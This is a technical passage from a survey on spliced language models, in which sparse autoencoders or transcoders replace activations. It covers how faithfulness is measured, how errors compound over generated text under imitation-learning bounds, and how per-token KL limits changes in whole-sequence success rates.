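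Before testing the decoder-preserving SAEs on web text, Deshpande set a limit that their output KL could be at most 1% above that of the ordinary SAEs they were paired with. It was 1% to 3% lower in all three pairs. Deshpande then tested 2,048 prompts for indirect object identification, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small got 99.66% of these right without an SAE. Accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower with the decoder-preserving SAE spliced in than with the ordinary one, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in every pair.

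The drop is small, and it is a difference between two SAEs, not between an SAE and the original model. The evidence comes from only one task at one layer of a small model. But it shows that the SAE with the better average KL can be the worse choice for a specific behaviour. Anyone planning to use a spliced model for arithmetic or refusals should test those directly.

#### Positions beyond the training context

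A score on 256-token sequences doesn't measure fidelity beyond position 256. Long rollouts reach later positions, and the surrogate may never have received activations from them in training. For example, Gao and colleagues trained on 64-token contexts, which cover only 6% of the positions in a 1,024-token test sequence. An average over the whole sequence would mix the positions covered in training with the later ones, and separating them would require a plot of KL against position.

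Scoring a long document position by position shows whether the surrogate gets worse with distance from the start, without a generation test or any of the spliced model's own tokens in the context. The document should be at least as long as the rollouts that the spliced model is meant to produce.

### Does a smaller reconstruction error mean better predictions?

In 2024, experiments on GPT-2 small suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful for their size. Replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence, about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The gap was smaller for SAEs on attention outputs. These were early SAEs, trained with a penalty on feature activity, and newer designs have changed how much harm an error of a given size does.

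Gao and colleagues found that, at the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs raised GPT-2 small's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. When they changed only the size of the SAE and kept the number of active features fixed, reconstruction error closely predicted KL divergence and added cross-entropy, following a power law. This relation could break down when they changed the number of active features after training. Reconstruction error is therefore a fair guide to how much a surrogate changes the model's predictions only when comparing surrogates of the same design.

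Later work by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared SAEs with target averages of 80 and 160 active features. The number of active features barely affected variance explained, but the SAEs with more active features generally added less to the loss.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a reversal between two kinds of MLP replacement in Gemma 3 4B. Instead of a transcoder, they kept only the most active neurons of the MLP itself and passed the result through a trained linear map. Output KL fell below that of transcoders, while FVU remained much higher. Extra terms in the reconstruction then lowered FVU without improving KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn has no bearing on the model's behaviour. Part of the advantage may come from the training objective, however, since they trained the linear map on KL as well as on reconstruction. (Researchers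 can also fine-tune surrogates on output KL.)

None of these comparisons used random errors as a baseline, so they do not settle whether the 2024 ratio holds for current surrogates. They still support its practical lesson of measuring predictions as well as activations.

### How one splice affects the layers above it

An error at one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Later layers may damp or amplify it before it reaches the output, so the same reconstruction error can do more harm at one depth than at another. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured this in Llama-3-8B by splicing in a single SAE at different layers. The KL values below are converted from bits to nats.

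| Spliced layer | Mean KL (nats) | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.35 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 5.33 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 2.68 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.05 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 2.12 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 67.0% |

Part of the explanation is that later splices leave fewer layers in which an error can grow. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compared the original and altered activations a fixed number of blocks after the splice. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two blocks. Errors from the middle layers started smaller and accumulated over more blocks, and those from layers 24 to 30 started small and hardly grew. The late SAEs were therefore more accurate locally, and the layers after them amplified their errors less.

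The early-layer figures are bad enough to raise doubts about the test conditions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied a common TopK rule to all the SAEs at test time, whatever selection rule each was trained with, which may have made some perform worse. Depth also mattered much less in GPT-2 small, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

The same paper offers a certificate of faithfulness, which is an upper bound on the original model's average loss, computed from the spliced model's loss and the gap between the two models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative if the bound is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. The SAE at layer 20 meets this standard with 450,000 test sequences, even though the spliced model's top token matches the original's only 36% of the time. An informative certificate is therefore weak evidence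 that the two models would write similar text.

### Splicing several layers at once

Clean-input and sequential replacement can give very different scores for the same surrogates. Take two residual-stream SAEs, and let *x*₂ be the true activation at the upper one. In sequential replacement, the lower splice has already changed this activation to some other value, written with a tilde below, by the time it reaches the upper SAE, *S*₂. The total error after the upper splice is then

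$$S_2(\tilde{x}_2) - x_2 = \big[S_2(\tilde{x}_2) - \tilde{x}_2\big] + \big[\tilde{x}_2 - x_2\big]$$

The first bracket is the upper SAE's own reconstruction error, which may be larger than usual because its input is unlike its training data. The second is the error passed up from the lower SAE. In clean-input replacement, *S*₂ receives *x*₂ itself, so the total error is only *S*₂(*x*₂) − *x*₂.

Clean-input replacement is a very lenient test for ordinary residual-stream SAEs. Each SAE's output replaces the whole residual stream, so if the splices cover every position, the highest one overwrites the effects of all the lower ones. The score for four SAEs is then the same as the score for the top one alone. Transcoder outputs are instead added to the stream, so their errors remain in it.

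#### The ReSAE experiment

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two modes in *ReSAE*, where they call clean-input replacement "teacher-forced". Their starting point was that much of a layer's activation is information carried up from earlier layers, which separate SAEs each have to learn again. A residualized SAE, or ReSAE, avoids this by first using a linear map with a constant term to predict each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer's. The SAE then learns only what the map fails to predict. Adding the SAE's output to the map's prediction from the previous reconstruction rebuilds the full activation.

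Sequential replacement subtracts the same prediction from the altered activation before passing the result to the SAE. If an error from a lower layer has spread as the linear map predicts, the subtraction removes it from the SAE's input, making that input more like those the SAE was trained on. The error still persists after this step because the prediction is added back afterwards.

The main test used Pythia-1.4B, with splices at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Poduval and colleagues trained standard SAEs and ReSAEs with 65,536 features per layer, of which *k* = 40, 80, 160 or 320 were active. With clean inputs, ReSAEs did better on cross-entropy than standard SAEs at every sparsity level, although they explained less variance (78% to 86%, against 82% to 90%). At *k* = 320, ReSAEs reached a cross-entropy of 2.398, which is 0.138 above the original model's 2.260.

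Sequential replacement was harder for both standard SAEs and ReSAEs. Standard SAEs did better when very few features were active, but ReSAEs overtook them at *k* = 160 and 320. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a ReSAE reconstruction at layer 18 uses the active features of all four layers, while a standard SAE reconstruction there uses only that layer's active features.

The gap between the two modes is clearest in a second test on Gemma-2-9B, with four to seven spliced layers and *k* = 160:

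| Added cross-entropy, Gemma-2-9B | Clean inputs | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAEs | 0.026 to 0.058 | 0.743 to 1.093 |
| Standard SAEs | Higher than ReSAEs at every layer spacing | 1.591 to 2.371 |

For ReSAEs, sequential replacement added at least twelve times as much loss as clean-input replacement. Reporting only the clean-input figure would make the spliced model look nearly perfect.

Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the damage from several splices adds up. Their "overinteraction" is the added cross-entropy from splicing a set of layers *S* together, minus the sum of the amounts from splicing each layer alone:

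$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

A positive overinteraction would mean that the splices make each other worse. For standard SAEs in Pythia, it was negative, and strongly so at low *k*. If four splices each added 0.5 alone but added 1.4 when combined, the overinteraction would be 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6. The combined effect is probably smaller than the sum because the splices destroy some of the same information.

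Errors can still spread between layers despite the negative sign. Joint damage can be smaller than the sum of the separate damages and still far larger than the clean-input score suggests. A surrogate can also be inaccurate when the value is near zero. ReSAEs came much closer to zero from *k* = 80 upwards, which makes their joint effect easier to predict from single-layer tests, but they had a lower sequential loss than standard SAEs only from *k* = 160.

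A larger dictionary does not necessarily reduce error growth across layers. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed activations in their local replacement models and compared the resulting changes with those in the original model. With larger dictionaries, the replacement models matched the original model's top token more often, but the size of the changes differed more from the original's.

Clean-input and sequential replacement are both evaluated on fixed text, so neither includes errors caused by the spliced model choosing a different token. Sequential replacement is still the relevant mode for a spliced model that has to generate by itself, because clean-input replacement would also need the original model to process every new token.

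## How small errors per token can grow with sequence length

Imitation-learning theory bounds the error a spliced model can accumulate when it generates text. As before, the original model is the expert and the spliced model is the learner. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a small rate ε in the states the expert visits, the extra error over *T* steps can range from about ε*T* to ε*T*², depending mostly on what happens after a mistake.

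### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

The standard result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a rollout of *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner's choice differs from the expert's with average probability ε in the expert's states, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

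A short derivation, which Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give in outline, follows the first mistake. Start both models from the same prompt. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner would choose differently from the expert at step *t*, in the state that the expert has reached by then, so that ε is the average of ε_t over all steps. Until the first mistake, both have made the same choices and are in the same state. The first mistake therefore falls on step *t* with probability at most ε_t. It can add at most 1 to the cost of that step and 1 to the cost of each of the *T* − *t* steps after it. Summing over the possible positions of the first mistake gives

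$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps it can affect. The bound doesn't require mistakes at different steps to be independent. It also holds however the learner behaves after the first mistake, because the derivation assumes the maximum loss at every remaining step. The extra loss can never exceed *T*, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/*T*.

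Each assumption has a counterpart in a spliced model:

| Assumption | Counterpart in a spliced model |
|---|---|
| ε comes from states that the expert visits | The flip rate comes from text that the original model generated |
| The expert makes one fixed choice in each state | Both models decode greedily |
| Each step costs between 0 and 1 | Disagreement about a token qualifies, and so does a quality score on this scale; per-token KL has no upper limit |
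| ε averages over all *T* steps | The test text is as long as the rollout |
| Both start in the same state, and the same choice has the same effect | Both get the same prompt, and each chosen token joins the context |

The last assumption holds exactly. Published scores usually don't meet the first, because they are measured on web pages and other corpora. The bound applies regardless of how the learner was trained, so it covers surrogates trained to match activations as well as those trained to match tokens.

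For sampling, Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same bound with ε as the average total variation distance between the two models' distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is the lowest probability of drawing different tokens that the models can reach by sharing randomness. In the earlier tea example, the models gave "a" and "the" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 in opposite orders, so the distance is 0.05. Greedy decoding always produces different words at that position, while sampling with the best-matched random numbers does so only one time in twenty.

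### What a 1% error rate costs over 100 steps

A simple model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that the spliced model is either on track or lost at each step, and that a lost step costs 1. When on track, it becomes lost at the next step with probability ε. When lost, it gets back on track at the next step with probability *r*. The probability *b* of being lost at step *t* is then

$$b_t = (1-b_{t-1})\,\varepsilon + b_{t-1}\,(1-r), \qquad b_0 = 0$$

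and the expected number of lost steps is the sum

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\left[\,T - \frac{q\,(1-q^{T})}{1-q}\right], \qquad q = 1-\varepsilon-r$$

If mistakes are isolated, the chance of being lost is ε at every step, whatever happened before. This corresponds to *r* = 1 − ε, and the formula reduces to *L* = ε*T*. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, one step is lost on average.

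If the spliced model never recovers, *r* = 0 and

$$L = T - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big) = 100 - 99 \times 0.634 \approx 37$$

If the surrogate leaves a wrong state with probability 0.5 per step, each mistake lasts two steps on average, so *L* is about 2ε*T*, which is 2 steps when ε*T* = 1.

| Expected lost steps at ε = 0.01 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000 |
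|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated mistakes | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong state left with probability 0.5 per step | 0.2 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| First mistake never repaired | 0.5 | 37 | 901 |
| Bound *T*²ε, capped at *T* | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Without recovery from mistakes, the first tenfold increase in rollout length multiplies the loss by about 70, and the next multiplies it by 24. The loss grows nearly quadratically only while most rollouts are still free of mistakes. Once most contain a mistake, each extra step adds about one lost step.

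The bound gives 100 rather than 37 because it also has to cover the case where all the errors come early. An average error of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean that the spliced model always gets the first token wrong but would get every later token right if given the original model's contexts. If it never recovers from that first error, it gets all 100 steps wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text generation. A model learns to predict each output from the previous correct output, with error rate ε, and then has to run on its own outputs. The expected number of mistakes can reach

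$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which is about 29 for the same values of ε and *T*. The two-state model gives exactly this formula when *r* = ε, meaning that only a second mistake can undo the first.

Suppose the original model writes A B A B, always choosing the letter it did not write last, and the spliced model follows the same rule but slips 1% of the time. After one slip, every letter differs from the original's until the spliced model slips again. Compared position by position with the original's text, a 100-letter rollout therefore has about 29 wrong letters on average. But in any given context the spliced model still makes the original's choice 99% of the time, which amounts to an average of one mistake per 100 letters. Comparing finished rollouts would thus show severe compounding that comparing the models in the same contexts would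 not.

### Recoverability

Recoverability is a bound on how much one wrong step costs if the expert takes over afterwards. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total cost, from the current step to the end, of making choice *a* in state *s* and then letting the expert make all later choices. A problem has recoverability *u* if

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{expert}}) \le u$$

for every choice *a*, at every step and in every state that the learner can reach. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is then at most *uT*ε′, where ε′ is its error rate in the states that it visits itself.

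The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. It compares a rollout in which the learner makes the first *t* choices and the expert makes the rest with one in which the learner makes only the first *t* − 1. The two differ only in who makes choice *t*. If the learner and the expert agree on that choice, the costs are equal, and otherwise they differ by at most *u*. The differences for *t* = 1 to *T* add up to the extra cost of a rollout by the learner alone over one by the expert alone, which is therefore at most *u* times the expected number of disagreements.

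If *u* stays constant as rollouts get longer, the total loss grows linearly with *T* at a given ε′. If one wrong choice can spoil everything that follows, *u* is about *T* and the loss grows quadratically again. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that keeping the total loss proportional to length in this second case can require an error rate that shrinks as 1/*T*. A spliced model would then need a tenth as many errors per token at 1,000 tokens as at 100.

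In text, *u* depends on the mistake and on how the cost is measured. If the spliced model writes "the" where the original would have written "a", the original can usually finish the sentence sensibly. But if the spliced model starts an answer with "No" instead of "Yes", the rest of the original's output might support the wrong answer.

A fixed-text score can't supply ε′, which comes from the spliced model's own rollouts. It gives at best ε, the rate in the original model's contexts. A bound in terms of ε depends on how well the learner itself recovers from a mistake. Let *v* be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the learner carries on afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *vT*ε. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a version of this bound that uses an upper limit on the learner's whole future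 cost.

*u* and *v* can be very different. If the cost counts only disagreements with the original model in the same context, *u* is at most 1, because the original never disagrees with itself. But *v* could be close to *T*, because one odd token might push a surrogate so far from its training data that the spliced model gets nearly every later token wrong. So even if the original model can recover from strange text, that is no evidence that the spliced model can. A fixed-text score therefore supports a prediction of linear growth only when there is also some evidence about *v*.

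### Can a better learner avoid quadratic growth?

Ross and Bagnell illustrated quadratic growth with an example in which one learner does badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this proves little about imitation in general, because behaviour cloning solves the example perfectly after one demonstration. They looked for a limit that applies to every learner, however it uses its data.

Their setting has a finite set of |*S*| states and *N* demonstrations by the expert, each *T* steps long. The learner does not know in advance how actions change the state. For any learner, they prove, some problem exists where the expected loss is at least a constant times

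$$\min\left\{T,\ \frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}\right\}$$

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no other method can improve on its worst-case growth with *T*. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. The worst-case loss grows as the square of 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon.

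In the hard problem of Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert's action at every state earns a reward and leads to a new state drawn at random. Any other action leads to a state with no reward for the rest of the rollout. Most draws give one common state, but each of many rare states comes up with probability 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of demonstrations. The right action can change from step to step, so a demonstration helps only if it visited the same state at the same step. With 999 demonstrations and 100 rare states, each step has a 10% chance of landing on a rare state. About 37% of the time, no demonstration will have covered that state at that step, so the learner has to guess on nearly 4% of its steps.

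In this problem, the learner does no better if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, as in DAgger, an algorithm that retrains a learner on its own states. If the learner departs from the expert's action, it falls into the dead end and can learn nothing more about the other states in that rollout. It learns the most by following the expert at every step, which produces another demonstration. *N* rollouts with questions therefore give the learner no more information than *N* recorded demonstrations.

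Text generation differs from this problem in ways that favour the learner. A researcher can query the original model on any prefix without first reaching it in a rollout. A mistake rarely makes recovery impossible. The effect of each choice is also known exactly, since the chosen token is appended to the context. When the learner knows the effects of actions and the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss grows at most as |*S*|*T*^1.5/*N*, and their lower bound for that setting is only linear in *T*. None of these formulas gives a usable number for a language model, because almost every long context is new, which makes |*S*| extremely large, and because a neural network relies on generalising between contexts instead of memorising each one.

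The lower bounds concern learners that could copy the expert perfectly given enough demonstrations, but a surrogate with a few active features per token may be unable to match the original model everywhere, however much data it sees. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners with such limits in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* and argue that they need to interact with their environment. If some mistakes are unavoidable, it matters which ones the learner makes, and demonstrations by an expert who never makes them don't show their consequences. The worst-case result about querying the expert is therefore a weak reason to dismiss training on a spliced model's own rollouts.

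### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

Errors can grow much faster when the learner outputs real numbers, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this even for systems that look easy to control. In their main result, the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody acts on the system and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, for every learner from a broad class there is such a system where the loss in use is at least a constant times

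$$\min\{1.05^{T}\,\epsilon_n,\ c\}$$

Here ε_n is an error level that some algorithm can achieve on the expert's data with *n* demonstrations, and *c* is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner is. Growing by a factor of 1.05 per step, the loss doubles about every 14 steps and increases 130-fold in 100. If the system is unstable on its own, this factor rises to 2, and the result applies to every learner that learns only from demonstrations, provided the system has enough dimensions.

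The cause is uncertainty about how the system responds. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate it with a one-dimensional system in which the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t, \qquad \rho > 1$$

The learner must keep *x* near zero without knowing the sign. If it uses a proportional response, *u* = *kx*, each step multiplies *x* by either *k* + ρ or *k* − ρ, depending on the sign. For any *k*, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of ρ or more, so the error keeps growing in one of the two possible systems. With ρ = 1.1, an error of 0.001 grows to at least about 0.12 after 50 steps in that system. Demonstrations don't reveal the sign if the expert always keeps *x* at zero.

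In a simulation of the stable construction, the loss on held-out expert data fell throughout training while performance in rollouts worsened. Random actions did better than every trained policy. Choosing a checkpoint by its loss on expert data would have selected one of the worst.

The exponential result covers only learners whose average action varies smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on that state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, did better in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both remedies and derives bounds whose main error term does not grow with the horizon.

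### Why text is different

A spliced model has continuous activations but discrete outputs, so it is not obvious whether the continuous or the discrete theory applies. Two features of transformers suggest the discrete one.

An error that stays in the activations can compound only a limited number of times. It moves only upwards through the layers, so it passes through at most as many layers as the model has, whether the text is 100 or 10,000 tokens long. If it grew by 5% per layer, it would be about 2.4 times as large after 18 layers and then stop growing. Errors can keep compounding for the length of the text only by changing the generated tokens, which are fed back into the model as input.

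Second, choosing a token can erase an error completely. Suppose that splicing shifts the log-odds between the two leading tokens by 0.24, as in the tea example. If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, a shift of 0.12 is enough to reverse their order. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, reversing them takes a shift of 2.9, so greedy decoding still outputs the same token, and the next context is identical to the one the original model would have produced. In robot control, a slightly wrong force leaves the robot in a slightly wrong position, so the error carries over to the next step.

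At the near tie, the same small error produces a completely different word, which stays in the context. With sampling, neither outcome is certain. The two models would draw different tokens with a probability of at least 5% at the near tie and about 1% at the confident position.

This difference also explains why the quadratic bound is useless for continuous actions. The bound depends on how often the learner matches the expert exactly, and a learner that outputs real numbers almost never does. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example where the average distance from the expert's action shrinks as 1/*n* with more data, while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. Because tokens can match exactly, the bound is useful for text. If each token's cost is between 0 and 1, the total expected cost grows at most quadratically with sequence length, no matter how much an early mistake changes later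 tokens.

Rounding continuous actions to a finite set is an intermediate case. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and a small change in state only slightly changes the probabilities of the rounded actions. They also show that a rounding scheme with a small average error can violate the second condition and lead to large losses.

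This result isn't a guarantee for language models, because text has no obvious distance under which contexts that differ by one word are always close. Adding "not" to an instruction, for example, can reverse the right response. Under greedy decoding, a small change in probabilities can also change the chosen token when two tokens are nearly tied. But exponential growth can be ruled out without this result. The token a model chooses is exactly the token that enters the context, so there is no rounding error to control and the ordinary bound for discrete choices applies.

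### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

A popular argument holds that language models cannot produce long correct answers. If each token is wrong with probability ε, the argument goes, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate ε per token, the probability that n tokens contain no errors is (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.01, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Concluding that long outputs are almost always wrong also requires assuming that errors can't be repaired and that only one answer is acceptable.

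Whether or not mistakes are independent, the exact probability of making none is the product of the factors 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is the chance of a mistake at step *t* given that none has occurred so far. Concentrating the risk in a few difficult tokens changes this probability little. Ten tokens with a 10% risk each give a 35% chance of success, close to the 37% for a hundred tokens with 1% each. Differences between prompts have a much larger effect. If half of all prompts carry no risk and the other half carry 2% per token, the average risk per token is still 1%, but 57% of answers are correct at 100 tokens and 50% at 1,000.

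The two-state model's figure of 37 lost steps also assumes that errors are irreparable. With a recovery probability *r* of 0.5 per step, the share of steps on track settles at *r*/(ε + *r*), or 98%, and stays there as the text grows. A wrong token remains in the context, but a language model can correct itself in the next sentence, and an error in a calculation does no lasting harm if the model corrects it before giving the answer.

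Most tasks also accept many answers, so a different token may be a synonym or the start of another valid proof. If the flip rate is 1% per token and only one flip in fifty spoils the answer, the harmful error rate is 0.02% per token, and about 82% of 1,000-token answers contain no harmful error. The argument that small errors compound is much stronger for copying a long password, where every character has to be right and the model cannot correct earlier ones.

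The formula uses only the error rate in contexts that are still free of mistakes, so it does not describe compounding error. It is therefore a reasonable estimate of when a spliced model's greedy rollout first departs from the original model's, since for that purpose only one token is acceptable at each position and no later token can undo a departure. At a constant flip rate of 1% on the original model's own rollouts, half of all pairs would have separated by token 69, whether or not the spliced model's text gets worse afterward.

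## What per-token KL implies for whole sequences

When both models sample, the sum of per-token KL over a text measures exactly how far apart their distributions over whole sequences are.

### The chain rule

For a given prompt, let *P*(*w*) and *Q*(*w*) be the probabilities that the original and the spliced model write the continuation *w*. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

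$$\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{P(w_t \mid c_t)}{Q(w_t \mid c_t)}$$

Here *c*_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position *t*. The KL divergence between the two sequence distributions is the average of the left side over text sampled from the original model. In such text, each token is a draw from the original's distribution in its context, so the average of each term on the right over that draw is the per-token KL, *D*(*c*_t). Therefore

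$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim P}\big[D(c_t)\big]$$

This chain rule is exact and doesn't require errors at different positions to be independent.

The average per-token KL has to use contexts the original model writes. Suppose the original writes "a" with probability 0.9 and "the" with probability 0.1, while the spliced model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The first token's KL is 0.037 nats. If the next token's KL is 0.01 nats after "a" and 1 nat after "the", the KL for the pair is 0.037 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.146 nats. Weighting the second token's KL by the spliced model's probabilities would give 0.245 nats, which is not the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over pairs.

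Measurements on text that the spliced model did not write can bound its behavior in its own rollouts, because it can reach unusual contexts only by moving probability away from the tokens that the original would write. *D* includes this shift at the point of departure. The bounds below assume the worst case for everything after that point, so it does not need to be measured.

Diffusion language models don't have this property. They start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that a student of this kind can match its targets perfectly on every partly masked training text and still generate almost nothing but invalid text. For example, if every valid text is either all A or all B, a student can correctly give each masked position a 50% chance of A. But if it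 fills ten positions independently, the probability that the result is valid is only 1 in 512. An autoregressive model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so the chain rule excludes this failure.

### Which text and which decoding settings

A surrogate's score on fixed text can bound its generation error if the original model generated that text from the prompts of interest and the samples are as long as the planned rollouts. On such text, the surrogate's added cross-entropy equals the per-token KL on average, because KL is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over tokens drawn from the original, where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities the original and the surrogate assign to each token.

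Measuring KL on web text gives no such bound, because *D* can be small in web contexts but large in those that the original model tends to write. If the original model were never more than *W* times as likely as the corpus to produce a given context, the average of *D* over the model's own contexts would be at most *W* times the corpus average. But *W* can grow exponentially with length. If the model gives each token of a 100-token text 1.05 times the probability that the corpus does, it is about 130 times as likely to produce the whole text. A low KL on web text is still evidence that the surrogate works in some contexts.

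The decoding settings matter too, because they change both distributions. In the tea example, "a" and "the" are nearly tied and the KL is 0.006 nats. A temperature of 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the original model writes "a" 76% of the time and the spliced model 24%. The KL rises to 0.62 nats, about a hundred times as much. A score computed at temperature 1 therefore doesn't bound the error of rollouts at lower temperatures.

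Greedy decoding is the limit of this process. The original then gives "a" a probability of 1 and the spliced model gives it 0, so the KL is infinite. KL between greedy choices is either zero or infinite at every position, so the bound provides no useful information beyond the flip rate. Top-p sampling, which drops the least probable tokens, also makes KL infinite if the spliced model drops a token that the original keeps.

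### From KL to success rates

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The answer is correct" is such an event, and so is "the code passes its tests". TV between the sequence distributions therefore limits how much splicing can change any success rate, in either direction. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives two standard limits on TV, the Pinsker and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities. With *K* for the KL divergence over whole sequences, they are

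$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{K/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-K}}$$

Pinsker's inequality gives the lower limit up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber above that, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). Pinsker's becomes useless at 2 nats, where its limit reaches 1. With an average of 0.02 nats per token, they give these limits:

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
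|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 10 | None | 0.99998 |

Splicing can change a success rate by at most 32 percentage points over 10 tokens. Over 100 tokens the limit is 93 points, which is nearly uninformative. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a change of at most 10 points only if the total KL is no more than 0.02 nats. For a 1,000-token rollout, that is 0.00002 nats per token, and published splices often have a KL thousands of times larger.

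The change can be small even when the limit is high. For example, two models can differ mainly in their choice of synonyms, which raises KL but hardly affects whether an answer is correct.

Knowing the original model's success rate can tighten the limit. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives both inequalities by reducing the two distributions to a pair of outcomes, such as success and failure. This reduction can't increase KL. If *p* and *q* are the original's and the spliced model's success rates, then

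$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K$$

Suppose the original model succeeds 95% of the time. If the total KL is 0.2 nats, the spliced model must succeed at least 70% of the time, so the largest possible drop is 25 points, not 32. At 2 nats, its success rate could be as low as 10%.

Applying the limit to each prompt separately and then averaging the results can also give a tighter limit. If the total KL is 200 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the mean is 2 nats, which limits the change in overall success rate to 93 percentage points. Averaging the per-prompt limits gives 1 point, because the two models behave identically on the other 99% of prompts. This requires a KL estimate for each prompt, averaged over several rollouts.

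Pinsker's inequality also gives a partial check for greedy decoding. If the original's top token leads the runner-up by a probability margin *m*, the surrogate can pick a different token only if the TV at that position is at least *m*/2, which means a KL of at least *m*²/2 at temperature 1. A lead of 0.5 therefore rules out a different choice wherever the KL is below 0.125 nats. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, even a small KL doesn't rule one out.

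### When behaviour cloning avoids dependence on length

The limits above grow with length if per-token KL is constant, but training can make per-token KL smaller for longer texts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning with log-loss, which is cross-entropy on the expert's choices, can avoid dependence on the horizon, the length *T* of a rollout.

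Adding up log-loss over a rollout gives minus the log-probability of the entire rollout. Minimising it is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole sequences, and the standard guarantees for that method don't mention *T*. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which is at most 2 and never exceeds KL:

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_w \big(\sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)}\big)^2$$

Suppose training picks one of *M* candidate models after seeing *n* rollouts by the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between expert and learner is then at most 2 ln(*M*/δ)/*n*. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and *R*, Foster and colleagues show that the learner's expected reward falls short by at most 4*R* times this distance. Their combined bound is

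$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

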